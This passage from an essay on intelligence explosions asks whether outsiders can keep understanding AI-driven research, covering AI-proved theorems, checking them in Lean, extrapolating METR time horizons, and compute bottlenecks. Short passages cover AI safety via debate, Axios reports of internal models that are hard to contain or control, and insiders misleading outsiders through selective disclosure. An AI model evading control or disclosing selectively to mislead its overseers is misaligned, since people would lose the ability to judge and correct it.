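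People understood another AI result almost at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables (the guests in the example above) takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a method whose exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n). As n grows, this becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is. Lance Fortnow, who had worked on interactive proofs, described the result two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up the best possible bound for simplicity. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version for understanding the argument. He thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified OpenAI's proof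 himself.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that people can understand what they could not have found, at least when the discovery has a short explanation.

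Even a result that people understand may be of no practical use to them. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The refutation changed what theorists believe about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one, but the algorithm is no faster than trying every possibility on any problem that fits in a computer.

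The two cases differ in how much a reader must already know. The Riemann proof is probably more like a singularity, because insiders in a singularity would build each result on earlier ones that outsiders had not yet absorbed. The supply of results is also growing quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that, by its account, had taken its models an average of three hours each. A mathematician who needed a month to digest each paper would take about sixty years to read them all.

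### Solving as a proxy for understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Tao. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems but called solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it from a textbook. They feared that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy this process, and that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without people willing to develop them.

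The Riemann proof came after the declaration and closely fits its warning. People learned that the hypothesis was true, as most experts had long believed, but did not immediately gain the insight they had hoped a proof would bring. The rapid work on shorter versions and guides shows that mathematicians will go on trying to understand a result after they know it is true, which is some evidence against the medallists' gloomier fears.

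Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may "take a village" to interpret what AI produces. The precedent is fair, but the mathematicians who proved the classification each understood their own part and could explain it to the others, while the people interpreting the Riemann proof had to start from code.

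The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, because it lets people see that a claim is true without relying on testimony. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not count himself as knowing them until he has worked through them. A Lean check is an unusually good authority, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it without having to trust the author. Still, Friedman is right that it doesn't show the checker why a result is true.

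### Whether the claim is the right one

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they think it does. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless author might state it in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it.

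A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds. "Every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" is true, since there are no such numbers, and the same fault could go unnoticed among thousands of definitions in a longer statement. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it uses definitions that people had already examined.

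Sometimes the formal claim differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its October results, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a hurried reader could easily have taken the presence of checked code as proof of the main result. Torres reports a related problem, which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof did not show that the written argument was sound.

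### Claims with no formal statement

Most of what outsiders would want to know cannot be stated formally. For example, "This research plan is wise" cannot be written in Lean, because nobody has an exact definition of wisdom. Anyone checking such a claim has to rely on judgement, and people disagree about such questions far more than they do about proofs.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement by having AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The paper estimated that humans would match them 77% of the time. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reran the test that November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Models had evidently not improved at judging research as much as they had at proving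 theorems.

A human reviewer who matched the experts 77% of the time would match them on all of ten independent choices only about 7% of the time, whereas a sound kernel is as reliable on the last step of a proof as on the first. The experts' labels are also opinions, so matching them doesn't show that a plan will work, and experts might be poor judges of a plan that a superhuman mind devised.

Interactive proofs suggest a partial remedy. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge. Each would attack the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge would have to settle only one small disputed point. The researchers showed that, with ideal play, a judge limited to quick checks could decide any question in PSPACE. This result holds only if the judge decides the last point correctly. In a debate about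 a research plan, that point might be whether a risk is acceptable, which is no easier to check than the plan itself.

Outsiders could also test a plan by trying it, as they would a bridge or a vaccine, but its effects would still take time to appear in the outside world. If a treatment might cause harm after ten years, people would have to wait ten years to find out, however quickly the insiders designed it.

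People who submit claims for checking choose which ones to submit, so a checker who confirms a theorem learns nothing about the author's other work. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Torres reports he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Nobody could have learned from the 17 million lines what the constraint was, or what else the company's internal models had done by then. Insiders could mislead outsiders this way without making a false claim. For example, they might prove that a reactor will survive an earthquake of a certain strength but leave out that it would fail in a flood. Outsiders could ask for a proof about floods, but they would have to think of that risk themselves.

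## Whether trends measured from outside hold through an acceleration

Outsiders who cannot rely on insiders to tell them what matters can still take their own measurements. They can choose one overall measure, such as the world's economic output or the speed of its best computers, record it for as long as possible, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve. A water company can forecast a town's demand this way without knowing why any household turns on a tap. Unlike a forecast based on an agent's goals, this method doesn't require guessing what anyone wants. But it assumes that the process behind the curve will keep working as before, and an intelligence explosion would change that process.

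### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson applied the method to all of human history, which he divided into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. He estimated a doubling time of about 250,000 years for foragers, in addition to the 900 years for farming and 15 for industry that Hutter quoted. The changes from one mode to the next were rare and came with little warning.

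If another change of the same kind is coming, past changes give a rough idea of its size. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Dividing 15 years by these numbers gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) attributes a range of a month to a year to Hanson's 1998 work, and quotes a 2008 blog post in which Hanson expected a doubling time of a week to a month. In the post, Hanson also expected the transition to take a few years at most, and thought it might already be overdue.

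Over a year, an economy that doubles annually becomes twice as large, one that doubles monthly about 4,000 times as large, and one that doubles weekly about 4.5 quadrillion times as large. A handful of past transitions cannot settle which of these rates to expect. They do suggest that growth will jump to a new steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate as in the doubling schedule, though this forecast could be wrong. World output, the quantity Hanson tracks, has lately grown by only about 3% a year, so it does not yet show a new growth mode.

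### Curves made by human minds

Yudkowsky's main objection is that these curves come from a period when the human minds producing them hardly changed. He recalls asking Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where $1,000 would buy a computer a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would provide the inventions needed to keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers improve chips and faster engineers should improve them faster, as in the doubling schedule. He asked whether anyone would expect minds a million times as fast as ours to take eighteen months to develop their next generation of chips.

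The Lucas critique in economics describes a similar problem. In the 1970s, economists had data showing that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but the data came from a period when the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank let inflation rise in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of people's behaviour, since a pattern in economy-wide data may last only as long as the policy that produced it.

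One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the ratio had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could proceed safely because he understood the delayed neutrons, but someone who knew only the past readings and kept adding uranium would have had no warning that the reaction could speed up so much.

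Hanson answered that it is far too easy to invent theories about hidden causes. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that we should test an idea on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. People who reason from the details of a case usually say that it is an exception to the old rules, as many said of internet companies in the 1990s. In the 1998 symposium, Hanson had also pointed out that computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' task became harder as they improved.

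Yudkowsky accepted that chips might get harder to design, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if this happened suddenly, just as AI took over the work. He also complained that people who extend curves cannot agree on which one to extend. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the shifts to farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose past predictions of a new world, all of which had failed.

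Even so, Yudkowsky conceded that his own model gave only a direction, "way up", not numbers. Hanson's series also includes at least one change in the minds producing the growth, because he counts the arrival of humans about two million years ago as a transition. The objection is therefore stronger against a specific doubling time than against the idea that growth can move to a faster mode. Yudkowsky's case for looking at causes is persuasive, but an outsider who could no longer follow the insiders' work would find those causes increasingly hard to study.

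### A doomsday that has passed

One famous extrapolation has just reached its final date. In *Doomsday* (1960), the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N grows without limit as t approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, whereas a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year stays finite at every date. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population makes faster technical progress, which lets the population grow by a larger percentage. The doubling schedule described earlier has similar feedback. Its speed ratio at the end of each doubling is 4 / (4 − t), where t is now the number of years from the start, so it follows nearly the same curve with a different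 final date.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the formula gave slightly low estimates, and the actual population fell below its curve only in the mid-1990s. On the day the formula predicted an infinite population, there were about 8.3 billion people.

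The growth rate gave an earlier warning. The formula implied that annual growth would rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Instead, it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. An outsider who followed the rate as well as the total would have had about twenty years' notice.

The curve failed because people chose to have smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now, as more women go to school, use contraception and live in cities, and fewer children die young. Technology kept improving, but people no longer used the gains to raise more children. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a curve depends on the behaviour behind it, but not his expectation that the next break will be upwards.

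Chislenko drew a more general warning from such cases in 1998. He considered extending a trend without analysing its causes only "a mental exercise", like calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He recalled that people had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to a trend that is about to peak, because it is then the most exciting, and forget how excited they were about the previous one.

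### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Many people now watch a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To calculate it, METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

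P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

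In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The result depends heavily on where the curve begins. The last column below shows what each version of the trend implies for a model that starts with a 40-hour horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 40-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 530 hours |
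| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 1,900 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 11,800 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the forecasts range from about three months to nearly six years of human work. The shorter recent doubling times look like the upward break that Yudkowsky predicted, and some of the speedup may come from AI helping to build AI. But companies were also spending much more on training, and METR says its new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

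By early 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer tell where their limits lay. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

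METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The report added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

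METR has therefore extended its range, but how often it can do so is limited by how long people take to finish the tasks. To time people on a task that takes a month, it has to wait at least a month. In its January set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. At the current rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working month in about seven months and a working year in about twenty months. Outsiders would then have to use estimates for nearly all the tasks that matter, or find another measure.

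### What a step on the scale means

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human task time represent equal progress in AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Models therefore found it much easier to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend can seem to speed up or slow down partly because models have reached an easy or hard stretch of the scale.

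The doubling time of METR's time horizons has held up in at least one check. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28–47% just from counting people's failed attempts. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's score, as long as METR's human testers were equally skilled on easy and hard tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

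Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Whether AI is "accelerating" can therefore depend on the measure used. This is a bigger problem for claims about the general pace of progress than for forecasts of concrete events, such as when a model will first finish a given task.

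The research organisation Epoch AI still publishes another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It places models and tests on a common scale, so new tests can replace those that have become too easy. The essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on this index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, so the change was not limited to METR's coding tasks. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried these two and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

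METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its researchers did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, although they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models most easily on tasks of that kind.

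The difference is large in the companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the same models, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam got these estimates by converting scores on the Epoch index into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some may also come from real tasks that nobody could complete as set. Still, such errors would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that factor equals about eighteen months of progress, if real work follows the same trend at all. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly.

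### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

In early 2022, Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it below 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard. Both men had considered this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability. This single result is only mild evidence for his general view.

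Some forecasts of AI progress on software for 2025 were too fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that METR's horizon might reach eight hours by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. The doubling time that year was about 135 days, shorter than the historical 210, but there was no very large jump of the kind he had thought possible. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, was also too fast. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the scenario had models solving 85% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by the end of August, when they were at about 75%.

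Forecasts for 2026 could underestimate the pace of progress. In January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

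By November the figure was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of her range. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high about one time in five. Her range was therefore better than her comment in March suggests, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the year was not over.

These forecasts extended only a few months or years ahead, when people still directed the work. METR's trend was a useful guide over that period, with errors in both directions. None of the forecasts tested whether a trend would hold after machines had taken over the research.

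### Released and unreleased models

Another weakness of all these public curves is that outsiders mostly measure models that companies have released. METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, and warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable systems. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests.

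A constant delay between building and releasing models would do little harm to a forecast while progress was steady, but public models would fall further behind internal ones in capability as progress sped up. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a public model six months behind would have about a third of the internal model's horizon. If it doubled every month and the delay stayed the same, the public model would have one sixty-fourth.

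Companies might also stop releasing their best models. Axios reported that staff were already debating whether to keep future models for internal use. If companies did so, the trend in public models would flatten while the internal trend continued to rise. Unlike the survivors in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, outsiders would be present throughout, but they might conclude that progress had slowed because they would be measuring only the released models.

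Independent inspectors can reduce the problem if companies let them publish what they find. Earlier in November, METR released a study of Anthropic's internal data that suggested AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress. Naam writes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, but METR did publish a graph of capability scores that included some unnamed Anthropic models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways and found that a single large jump followed by a steeper trend fitted the points quite well. Without the underlying data, outsiders had little way to distinguish this pattern from a steady acceleration, and the two lead to very different forecasts for the following year.

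### How far informed forecasters differ

Forecasts by people who follow AI closely still differ by a decade or more. On 13 November 2026, Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how his own forecast had changed. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

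Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. His date and Patel's are not fully comparable, because full automation could come well after AI had matched the best experts. But Erdil also gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Patel expected AI to equal such experts at most a year or two after that.

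A major reason for Patel's change of mind was the speed of progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. METR's results suggest that AI is weaker at work that needs judgement, and nobody yet has a long record of progress on such work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in it to remain hard to establish. Patel's date is more plausible than Erdil's if the gains in mathematics soon spread to other research, but less plausible if AI's judgement improves slowly.

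## Whether the inner process still needs the outside

A process that gets its power, materials, experiments or money from outsiders has to deal with them at a pace they can manage. A mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain still has to tell a supplier which part it wants, and still waits a week if the part takes a week to arrive. Contact should therefore last at least as long as the insiders depend on outsiders, which could be much longer than the brief period of conversation Hutter expected.

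### Benford, More and Vinge on resistance

In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford said that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In physics, adding a term for friction can stop an equation from predicting that some quantity becomes infinite.

In the doubling schedule described earlier, the speed ratio r grows at a rate of r²/4 a year and becomes infinite after four years. If we subtract a resistive term of r³/4,000 from that rate, r can never exceed 1,000. But the term has little effect while r is small, so the ratio still reaches 500 only about ten days later than it would with no resistance. Benford's remark is mathematically correct, but a resistance strong enough to prevent an infinite result could still be far too weak to help an outsider keep up.

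Benford was thinking of glitches, power failures and human hostility. Those who took off would still have to protect their physical needs against "outraged humanity", and they would have to deal with the rest of us to command physical power. He did not expect this dependence to let outsiders follow them. He accepted that their ideas could pass beyond our horizon and thought most people would barely notice.

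Max More developed the economic side of the argument. Minds that were human except for their speed would still have to run experiments and wait for results. A superintelligence would need money and allies to change the world, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign their procedures. He expected change to speed up a good deal, especially if there were many superintelligences, but called this "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world where advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) arrived before superintelligence.

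Vinge replied to Benford that some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. He disagreed with Benford on only one point, because he found it plausible that the new minds "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, so much better than the old kind and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old. Bostrom, too, thought that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly.

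Neither of them said how soon "soon" was. Factories that people already run would have to build the first machines of an independent infrastructure. A new chip factory takes years to build today, so the insiders would probably depend on the outside for at least one round of construction at roughly human speed, even if they drew up perfect plans in an afternoon.

### A research cycle that is mostly thinking

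Suppose a research team spends 90 days thinking about a problem and then waits 10 days for a laboratory to run the test. If the team's minds become a million times as fast, the thinking takes about eight seconds, but the laboratory still takes 10 days. The cycle shrinks from 100 days to about 10, so it is at most ten times as fast. Amdahl's law applies again here because the laboratory step does not speed up.

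The result changes if insiders can also wait less. In the table below, simulations first replace nine-tenths of the laboratory work, and then robots do the rest ten times as fast.

| Change to the cycle | Thinking | Waiting | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Minds a million times as fast | 8 seconds | 10 days | 10 |
| Simulations as well | 8 seconds | 1 day | 100 |
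| Faster robots as well | 8 seconds | 2.4 hours | 1,000 |

The whole cycle could become a million times as fast only if the waiting also shrank by a factor of a million. That is possible for a test that runs entirely on a computer, but very unlikely for one that needs a crop to ripen.

The tenfold limit applies to the number of cycles, not to how much insiders learn. At a speed ratio of a million, 10 days of waiting would last about 27,000 subjective years. Insiders could spend some of that time choosing the next experiment, or learning more from the last result than a human team would. They could also ask outsiders to build more laboratories and run many tests at once.

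Even a tenfold speedup would be hard to cope with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents a scenario in which all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happen within ten years. People walk on the Moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Forethought expects actual progress to speed up more in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If so, outsiders would fall behind in some subjects long before others.

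### Estimates for AI research

The most important case is research on AI itself, because an intelligence explosion depends on it. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for something like a crop to grow. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes feedback in AI software from feedback that also involves making chips. The software loop needs the least from the physical world, since machines improve their own programs on existing computers.

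The software loop may still run short of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and beyond a certain point, adding researchers may not speed up progress without more computers.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, research output is

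Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is computing power for experiments and L is the labour of researchers, human or automated. Both start at 1. If L rises to a million while C stays the same, output grows about 250,000-fold when σ is 2, but only doubles when σ is ½. When σ is close to zero, output hardly grows, just as extra drivers would not help a company with only one lorry.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, for AI research. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so progress could speed up without many more computers. In their alternative model, which accounted for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero. They had limited data, particularly on wages and on how much computing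 goes into research, so the two results mostly show that the estimate depends heavily on whether progress requires the largest experiments.

The limit also depends on the starting balance between computing and labour. The formula above gives them equal weight, but companies may now be short of good researchers relative to their computers. If the weights were one-tenth for computing and nine-tenths for labour, the limit with σ at ½ would be a tenfold increase instead of a doubling.

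*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, also finds mixed evidence on computing. It concludes that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. Diminishing returns could also matter. The review measures returns to research effort by r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress fades over time if r is below 1, but the review says the limited evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. It also concludes that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

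Some research tasks might also remain in human hands. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI never takes over every task, and examines when AI labour can replace human labour in the rest. It deliberately leaves out the computing that experiments need. According to the September review, tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation elsewhere advances fast enough. The process could therefore accelerate even while it still needed outsiders for some tasks.

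A shortage of real-world data is another possible bottleneck. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, so an explosion would not need ever more data. If AI systems in a data centre invented a way to learn from few examples, the method would very probably work on real tasks too. This seems right for learning in general, though a system would still need some experience of a particular factory to run it well.

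*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bolder view, close to Vinge's reply to Benford. On this view, robotics might take longer than software, and regulation might slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but automated AI engineers would themselves solve "all the remaining bottlenecks". Nobody has yet tested this claim. It also concerns bottlenecks that more intelligence can remove, which may not include laws or a refusal to sell electricity.

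### What AI companies still need people for

Companies' own records give some idea of how much of the research loop still depends on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

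The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, a contrast that *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also emphasises. Their average success rate of 46% can therefore hide a step at which the whole process still has to wait for a person.

OpenAI had described this effect in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). As agents take over more work, the tasks hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. They still set priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

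But people are becoming less necessary for some of the work. OpenAI's researchers used to take technical problems to colleagues who held office hours. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. People may also be needed less for new ideas. According to The Rundown AI, researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent helped generate important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

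Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring dependence differently, by reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how labs allocate computing power. By the company's index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

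If Claude did that 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a larger effect. METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was nearly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, or benchmark progress may overstate research progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

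METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public cannot examine METR's reasoning on the question that matters most here.

METR has also compared the cost of people and AI agents using an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. Early results for the AI were disappointing on a contest to train a small language model quickly, though newer models might do better. As long as people remain the cheaper source of larger improvements, a company has a financial reason to keep them involved, regardless of law or loyalty.

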